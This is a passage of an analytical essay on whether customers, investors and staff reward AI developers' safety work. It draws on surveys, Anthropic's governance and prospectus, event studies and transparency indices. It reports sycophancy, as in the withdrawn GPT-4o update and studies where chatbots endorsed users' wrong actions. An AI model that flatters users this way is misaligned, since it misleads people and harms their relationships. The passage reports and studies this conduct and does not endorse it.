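The participants didn't have to pay for anything when they gave these answers. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou, who works at Profound, thinks the main obstacle is ignorance, because about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who did know scored 0.34 points higher on a zero-to-five scale of privacy tool use, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale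 was associated with an increase of only 0.17. This doesn't prove that information changes behaviour, since people who care about privacy are also more likely to look up the policy.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value to the bidder, and people who chose a personalised AI service tended to bid more than that. They may have been so willing to pay because the guarantee removed all doubt, which few real safety labels can do.

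Safety might also attract customers without raising the price they will pay. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI agent. Among those willing to pay, however, trust made no clear difference to the amount. If a good safety record raises trust, an investor who looks only for higher prices could miss the additional customers it brings in.

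Trust is a poor guide to market share. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT by trust, 59% put Claude higher. Yet only 7% of users mainly used Claude, while 58% mainly used ChatGPT. Unfamiliarity may be holding Claude back, since 76% of its users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. But people may also choose Claude because they already trust it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

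Privacy and protection from leaks benefit the person who pays for them, so these studies support the optimists only on safety that buyers can see. The studies don't measure what people would pay to protect a stranger.

### When customers prefer the less safe product

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

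The update had done well in most of OpenAI's own tests. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says that its offline evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI went ahead. In a statement Willison also quotes, it later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

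Customers' reactions thus helped the update pass testing, and a public backlash came only after its release. People may enjoy flattery in their own conversations but object once they learn that the chatbot flatters everybody. If so, customers can punish an obvious change like this one, but milder flattery might persist because nobody notices it.

Milder flattery was widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how 11 models respond to people who describe something they have done or plan to do. The models included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the withdrawn update. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Cheng and her co-authors also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of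 these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat the user's actions as justified or one instructed to treat them as unjustified. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

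In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Many described the chatbot as objective or fair, about as often as people in the other group did. A person misled by flattery can read every answer and still not see the error, and the other party to the quarrel never sees the conversation.

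But this experiment compared flattery with disapproval, and people might have liked a neutral chatbot just as well. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people hold short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

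Ibrahim and her co-authors also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned some people to have 12 conversations about personal problems with one of the three chatbots, and assigned others no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot. This difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so flattery may do less harm in ordinary use.

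Chat logs give weaker evidence of the same incentive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. But people who want a long conversation may be more likely to start a romantic one.

How much a developer gains from such flattery depends on how it earns money. Under a flat subscription, longer conversations use more computing power without bringing in more revenue, though they may keep customers from cancelling. With advertising, longer conversations can also increase revenue. A business that pays for an AI agent to check its software may dislike flattery, because an agent that praises faulty code costs it money. The experiments tested personal advice, and participants weren't choosing what to buy, so the results show a preference that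 could reward flattery but don't measure its effect on sales.

### Safeguards that customers dislike

Some safeguards protect outsiders but make the product worse for the customer. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack. Many businesses had negotiated contracts under which it stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this protection no longer applied to data sent to the new models, and that customers could not opt out.

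Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had warned its data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers" and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow; OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it would replace the rule. An executive said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

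Under the new system, which Anthropic began to roll out in November, businesses still have to keep the data for 30 days but can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both Anthropic and the customer, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide what to do, according to Metz. This should work well when an intruder has taken over a customer's account, but if the customer is the attacker, Anthropic has to judge from the alert alone.

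Pessimists can point out that customers objected to a safeguard that protects other people, a rival declined to copy it, and the developer made concessions. Optimists can reply that customer pressure produced a replacement that keeps the scanning and gives businesses more privacy. Settling this would require an outsider to measure how many attacks each system catches. Zou's results suggest that the conflict between privacy and safety extends beyond businesses, because her participants would pay most to avoid human review, which is one way to catch people who misuse a model.

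We also don't know how many sales Anthropic lost because of the original rule. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* cites figures from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by 70,000 companies. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors mainly blamed its high price, and the American government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw it for part of June. A better test would compare companies that had zero-retention contracts with similar companies that didn't. Both groups faced the same price and interruption, so if the first group avoided Fable more, the retention rule would be the likely reason.

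Refusals are another safeguard that can reduce sales, though customers rarely mind when a chatbot refuses to help plan a crime, since few of them want such help. In a test of ten chatbots that The New Republic describes, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks. A developer can lose more sales when the safeguard can't tell criminals from legitimate users. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests about computer security come from criminals, and that a filter blocks 9 of those and 2% of the rest. It then blocks about 200 legitimate requests. The developer loses the goodwill of the users who made them, while the people the filter protects never know that it helped them.

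Hiding a safeguard from users can add to their resentment. Anthropic angered AI researchers by initially concealing when Fable 5's safeguards were active, according to Fortune (2026). A user who gets a weaker answer without explanation can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard limited the answer. Open refusals avoid this problem, but they also let an attacker learn where the limits are.

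The same Fortune article describes a refusal that did lose customers for Anthropic. The company objected to contract language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which restricted military agencies' and defence contractors' use of its products. Some of those contractors may have had no objection to Anthropic's terms, so their absence from its customer list is weak evidence of what they wanted. In June 2026, the dispute was heading for the federal courts.

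### Why revenue growth doesn't prove indifference

A developer's revenue can grow after a serious incident even if the incident reduces its sales, because the loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned without the incident. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI. If it would have grown by 60% without losing business from unhappy customers, that lost business would have been about 9% of the sales it could have made that quarter.

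Fast growth among some customers can also hide the departure of others. The Indian Express reports from Anthropic's prospectus that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had left. If customers responsible for a fifth of the original spending had left, the rest would have needed to spend about 11 times as much as before to produce that figure. Spending by a few large buyers can hide departures too. The New Republic reports that two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

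Some customers stay because leaving is expensive, or because every rival has had similar failures. Others keep paying but stop using the model for sensitive work, which may not show in revenue for months. If the incident hurt only outsiders, customers may know about it and stay because they are indifferent to third-party harm, though they might react strongly to a failure that hurt them.

Slow growth also doesn't prove that customers have punished a developer. Zvi calls Anthropic's 45% growth disappointing by the company's own standards. His possible explanations include the retention rule, unpopular versions of its Opus model, a strong new model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in use. Of these, only the retention rule is a safeguard, and if it slowed growth, customers were punishing caution.

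A more reliable check compares the developer's customers, before and after the incident, with similar customers of a rival that had none. It should count renewals and new contracts separately, because a customer in the middle of a three-year agreement has had no chance to leave. If possible, it should also include what customers asked for when they renewed. A company that stays but demands an outside security audit is paying for safety, even if its spending goes up.

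## How to tell what investors, owners and staff reward

Frontier developers also depend on investors, who supply money; owners, who choose directors; and staff, who can take their skills to a rival. Any of these groups could reward safety work that customers never notice. Their influence is easiest to study at Anthropic, because American law required the company to publish its risks, finances and voting rules before it sold shares to the public.

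### What a prospectus can prove

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the registration statement for its shares contains an important falsehood or omission. This makes a prospectus more reliable than an interview, but its risk factors are weaker evidence than some other parts. Investors rarely sue a company for warning them too much, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's business might be more dangerous, or its lawyers might just have been more thorough.

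A statement is stronger evidence if it makes the shares harder to sell. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic as saying that AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. This claim helps to sell the shares and is hard to disprove. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits. This warning deserves more weight because it could put investors off.

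Delay matters because Anthropic's products become outdated quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

Many customers would have kept paying for older models, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that most of the revenue would disappear without new ones. Sales after a disappointing release are a better check. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) says that OpenAI's sales in late November were running almost 20% below its target for the quarter, and that the Wall Street Journal blamed the lukewarm reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. This suggests that developers lose sales when their newest model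 is weak, though the target may also have been too ambitious.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard. Yet in Zvi's reading of the filing, this kind of self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that competition pushes it towards a method that could produce models faster than it can check and safeguard them.

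Anthropic also wants a longer delay for everyone than it has adopted alone. The company has promised to wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help build the next one. Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to another German report, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Anthropic may be starting with a small experiment, but Gan's model would also predict this difference, because a developer can accept a longer delay if its rivals must wait too.

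Rivals can hurt Anthropic by being careless as well as by being fast. Boston 25 News reports that the company warns a serious accident with anyone's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This gives Anthropic a reason to want careful competitors, but it also weakens the reward for its own care, because a rival's accident could hurt it however careful it is.

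Zvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The company may have done this because it expected investors to dislike such costs. If so, the understatement is evidence about what investors reward, though nobody outside the company can confirm the motive.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Control of Anthropic is divided among several groups, and it is easiest to follow from the law down to the ordinary shareholder.

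1. **The legal form.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In practice, its duty to balance profit against the public interest protects directors who give up profit for safety more than it forces them to do so. Courts leave directors wide discretion, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A hospital that suffers an attack can't use this law unless it happens to own them.
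2. **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** Its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can choose directors who would.
3. **The founders.** Seven of them share control of a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.
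4. **The public.** Buyers of ordinary Class A shares get one vote per share. Even if they all vote together, they have only 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out. Google and Amazon hold shares with no ordinary vote at all.

Employees also receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters. According to Zvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

| Group | What it can do | What it can't do |
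|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | Dismiss the chief executive directly or decide ordinary shareholder votes |
| Founders | Decide ordinary shareholder votes and make a hostile takeover harder | Choose most of the directors on their own |
| Employees | Help the founders overrule the Trust | Decide ordinary shareholder votes |
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares, or sue if they own enough | Win an ordinary vote against the founders |

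Of these groups, only the founders and the directors can easily stop the release of a particular model. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust would have to work through the board, which has a two-director safety and risk committee. Once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share will expire and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any takeover of the board.

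The Class F share pays its holders nothing, but each founder also has more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express. At the closing price on November 30, each founder's holding was worth about $26 billion. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them about $5 billion. The trustees have no such stake, so they may be better placed to accept a costly delay, but they also know less about the models than the people who build them.

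This structure protects Anthropic's leaders both from investors who want faster growth and from those who want more safety. The Straits Times notes that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns. Shareholders with a similar complaint at Anthropic would need the founders' support to win a vote. A board member or investor should ask how the people in control have decided when safety and revenue conflicted, because the voting rules only show who made the decision.

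Investors might pay less for a company that can put other interests ahead of theirs. Before Anthropic's share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the shares for this reason. The shares sold for $83 each, above the original range of $70–78, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Investors still bought the shares, but they might have paid more for an ordinary company with the same products.

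### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

Formal control can fail in a crisis. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft, the largest of them, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

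The evidence is mixed on whether these events were a defeat for safety, as some people describe them. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The employees also had several reasons to support Altman, including loyalty, anger at the board's poor explanation and a planned sale of their shares that his departure had put at risk. Their letter shows that they could defeat the board, but not that they wanted OpenAI to move faster.

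In the month of the crisis, Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Soon afterwards, Kantrowitz (2023) asked whether people could trust Anthropic's own unusual structure, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. Anthropic's Trust has the same weakness as OpenAI's old board, since it can replace directors but can't make researchers stay. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by giving founders and employees formal votes, which makes a sudden revolt less likely but also makes it easier for insiders to overrule the people who are supposed to check them.

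In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. Delaware's attorney general secured a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, which on paper is a more direct safeguard than Anthropic's Trust has. But the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest.

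### What a jump in the share price can show

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company's market value rose by about $190 billion, a very large reward for caution if the delay caused it.

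Economists usually examine such claims with an *event study*. They estimate how much the shares would have moved without the news and subtract that from the actual movement. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rises by 1%. The expected return is 1.5%, so if the shares rise by 15.9%, their abnormal return is 14.4%.

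Researchers normally estimate α and β from a hundred or more earlier trading days. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six sessions before November 30, which gives five close-to-close returns. Researchers would also have to use those five returns to estimate how much the shares typically move for no particular reason. If that estimate were 8% a day, an abnormal return would have to exceed about 28% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a rise of 14.4% would fall well short.

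Large movements were common. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25 and rose 8.3% on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). They had already recovered 24% from their low before Amodei's announcement, closing at $91.88 on November 27.

Other events on November 30 could also explain the rise:

- **Index funds had to buy.** Anthropic joined MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes needed its shares. Investors had known about this for more than a week, and some would have bought early. But about 376 million shares changed hands that day, more than a third of the number that Anthropic had sold to the public, so a rush of orders could still have moved the price. It doesn't always do so. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100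 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).
- **Investors heard good news about sales.** An analyst estimated that Anthropic's annual revenue rate could rise from $81 billion at the end of October to about $89 billion in December. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists that estimate as good news and the training delay as bad news.
- **The delay may not have been entirely new.** The Indian Express had already reported a training delay from the prospectus. If this was the same delay, the November announcement told investors only how long it would last and why. Share prices respond to news, so an event study can miss the effect of anything investors already expected.
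- **Amodei made other proposals.** He published the delay in an essay that also called for tougher regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Investors may have thought that new rules would hurt Anthropic less than its rivals.

The cost of the delay could also be too small to see in the share price. Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year comes to about $9.3 billion in six weeks. Losing all of that would be a loss of less than 1% of the company's value before the rise, which was about $1.23 trillion, and ordinary share price movements would hide it. The loss could be much larger if a rival used the six weeks to gain a lasting lead.

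The rise on November 30 therefore shows only that investors' worry about the delay, if any, didn't outweigh whatever else was pushing the price up. A more precise test would use the minute Amodei's essay appeared. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, the shares opened at $96.71, so a third of the day's rise had happened before regular trading began. If the essay came out after the opening, it couldn't have caused that third. Researchers could also compare many delays and launches at several developers, since the other news would differ each time.

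Even a clear result would show only what is good for shareholders. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $50 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company but create a 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company and caused another $10 trillion of harm to others. Shareholders would have an expected gain of about $40 billion and everyone else an expected loss of $100 billion, so the share price should rise even though the release would do more harm than good.

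An index fund might prefer a slower race than an investor who owned only Anthropic, because the fund owns shares in many of the businesses that the disaster would damage. But the founders can outvote all the index funds combined.

### How much computing power goes to safety

A developer's sacrifices for safety are harder to fake than its executives' statements. Computing power is a useful measure of them, because chips used for safety research can't also train a stronger model or serve customers. Anthropic tells investors that it may be unable to train models or serve customers competitively if it doesn't divide its computing power well, according to Boston 25 News.

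The best-known promise came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years. Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said his researchers had sometimes struggled to get the computing power they needed. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that month that the team never received the promised amount. Leike then joined Anthropic.

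OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI's supply quadrupled, a fifth of the original supply would be only 5% of the new total.

The definition of safety work can change the figure just as much. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and development. Of the 40, it uses 4 for research into misuse and loss of control, and another 4 to train its models to follow instructions. Of the 60, it uses 4 to run filters that block dangerous requests. The developer could report that it uses 4% of its computing power for safety by counting only the research, or 12% by counting all three. It could also leave out the computing power that serves customers and report that the safety research and training make up 20% of the computing power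 it uses for research and development.

All of these figures would be accurate, but the higher ones include instruction training that even a careless developer would pay for. An investor comparing two companies should leave such work out and use the same definition for both. A change over several years at one company can be more informative than a single figure, unless the company has changed its definition.

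### Staff as a market for safety

Staff see the tests a developer runs and any warnings it ignores, so they can judge its safety better than its customers can. If good researchers prefer careful employers, a developer could gain from safety work even when that work protects only outsiders.

Dario Amodei describes a race to the top in recruitment. In an account that Zvi quotes, he says many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

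Zvi likes the idea but thinks it could mislead Anthropic's rivals. Candidates want to seem a good fit for the company's culture, so they may praise its safety work even if they came for other reasons, such as money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Observer, and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Candidates' choices between job offers would be better evidence than their explanations. If researchers regularly turned down higher offers from a less careful developer, the difference in pay would show roughly how much they valued safety, as long as the two companies' shares had similar prospects.

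Resignations show the same preference. Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and stopped working in AI. The State of AI reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". These people had inside knowledge, and Coxon gave up stock options, so their concerns deserve more attention than an outsider's. But Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and two departures can't show whether safety staff leave more often than others.

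Where departing staff go also matters. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gained a researcher when Leike moved there, but no competitor benefited when Coxon left the industry. Resignations can also make a developer less careful, because the people most worried about safety are the most likely to leave. Someone assessing a developer should therefore compare departure rates across teams and check whether those who left were replaced by people with the same authority.

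Zvi's main objection to the race to the top is that Anthropic has to build some of the most powerful models to set an example others want to follow, which pushes its rivals to build them faster. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the industry's best safety practices are inadequate. He also argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi agrees that it sometimes does this, but says it doesn't always.

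The small model of a race shows why copying good practice may not be enough. Suppose that every firm adopts a tool that halves the chance of failure at any given speed, so that the winner's system fails with probability s/2 instead of s. Setting the derivative to zero as before gives

s = 2(n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nL)

Each firm puts twice as much into speed, and the risk of failure does not change. With two firms and L at zero, for example, each raises its speed share from a third to two thirds, and the risk stays at 33%. The extra speed cancels the whole safety benefit because of the model's simple assumptions. In Gan's model, developers also responded to better safety research by going faster, but this cancelled only part of the benefit.

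The result would be different if firms copied a limit on speed. If both firms in the example agreed to put no more than 10% into speed, the risk would fall to 10% without the tool and to 5% with it. Listing the practices that rivals have copied, and asking which ones slow them down, therefore helps to show whether recruitment makes AI development safer. A new testing tool may let a developer release its next model sooner, which a mandatory waiting period can't do. But a rival has less reason to copy a waiting period, unless it would lose enough good researchers by refusing.

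## How to judge what developers disclose and withhold

Customers, investors and job candidates can reward a developer's safety work only if they know about it. Most of what they know comes from the developer, which chooses what to publish. Two results from economics help interpret those choices.

### What a company's silence tells buyers

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose cars are worth anything from 0 to 100 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 60, only owners who value their cars at 60 or less will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays 60. A lower price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average remaining car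 is still worth a quarter less to buyers than the price. Nobody trades, although every trade could have made both sides better off.

Developers that can't prove their models are safe face a similar problem. They are unlikely to leave the market, but they can save money by cutting safety work that customers can't see. A careful developer then has higher costs than a careless one but gets the same price.

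Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that this problem can solve itself if companies can prove their quality. Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the price equals the quality buyers expect. If no company discloses anything, each gets 50. Every company above 50 will therefore publish proof of its quality to get a higher price. Buyers then know that the silent companies are no better than 50 and pay them only 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This continues until nearly all have disclosed, because buyers assume the worst of any company that hasn't.

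If disclosure is costly, the process stops early. Suppose it costs 15, and let t be the quality at which disclosure is just worthwhile. Companies below t stay silent, so their average quality, and their price, is t/2. A company at t that discloses keeps t − 15. Setting the two equal gives

t − 15 = t/2, so t = 30

Companies with a quality below 30 stay silent and get 15 each. A company with a quality of 25 would keep only 10 if it disclosed, because disclosure costs 15. If the cost doubles to 30, companies below 60 stay silent, and if it rises to 50, no company gains by disclosing.

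The argument also assumes that buyers notice when a company stays silent. If half of them don't and still value a silent company at 50, its price is the average of 50 and t/2. With a disclosure cost of 15, companies below about 53 now stay silent.

Buyers must also know that the developer has something to disclose. A developer that never ran a test has no result to publish, and outsiders can't tell it apart from one that is hiding a bad result. This gives developers a reason not to run the test.

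### Why disclosure is costly in AI

Publishing details can help rivals. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force developers to reveal proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. Developers also guard information about their computing power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests they may regard it as a competitive advantage.

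Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. A developer that lists the books it trained on gives their authors evidence for a copyright claim, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. If a developer publishes a model's risks, anyone the model later harms can argue that the developer knew about them.

An honest disclosure may gain a company little if readers can't verify it. In the example above, suppose readers value a company that discloses at halfway between the quality it claims and what they would think it worth if it stayed silent. A company whose quality is 60 would then be worth 45 to them if it disclosed and 30 if it didn't. The difference just covers the cost of 15, so companies below 60 stay silent. If readers believed every claim, only companies below 30 would.

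Readers have reason to doubt the test results that AI developers report. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being more capable. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

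Companies' disclosures fit the theory fairly well. Twelve of the 13 companies reported capability tests, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results can be used in a lawsuit against the company that made it.

A developer may also lose nothing by leaving out a test that buyers don't care about, such as a test of whether its model helps criminals attack people other than the buyers.

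### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the newest edition, published in December 2025, 34 questions cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers separately score every answer, and companies can then contest the result.

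| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The method changed each time, so the rise and then sharp fall in the averages may not reflect changes in openness alone. In 2023 the researchers looked for information that companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which made public new information on an average of about 17 questions per company. For 2025 they replaced or changed all but nine of the questions and made several harder.

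They also scored four companies for the first time. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 41. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advises caution in interpreting the fall in the average.

Some of the decline is probably real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than 10. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A cleaner test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged questions.

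A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into answering. Companies gained almost 10 points on average by correcting or adding to the researchers' first assessment. A missing answer could therefore mean that the company was hiding something or that nobody there had time to fill in the form.

Wan and colleagues argue that commercial pressure can't explain most of the variation in scores. IBM scored 95 while xAI scored 14, so companies evidently have some choice. But IBM may have less to lose by being open. It told the researchers that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and it isn't competing to make the most capable model. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which are more likely than individuals to ask for documentation.

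Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, publishing the ranking may get the lowest-scoring of them to disclose more, without giving the others a reason to do the same.

A question about water use counts as much towards the total as one about risk tests, so a reader interested in safety needs the separate results as well as the total. On the five questions about risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%, Google and Meta 20%, and xAI zero.

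### What the safety index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. The newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts read the evidence for each company and gave it grades from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

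| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

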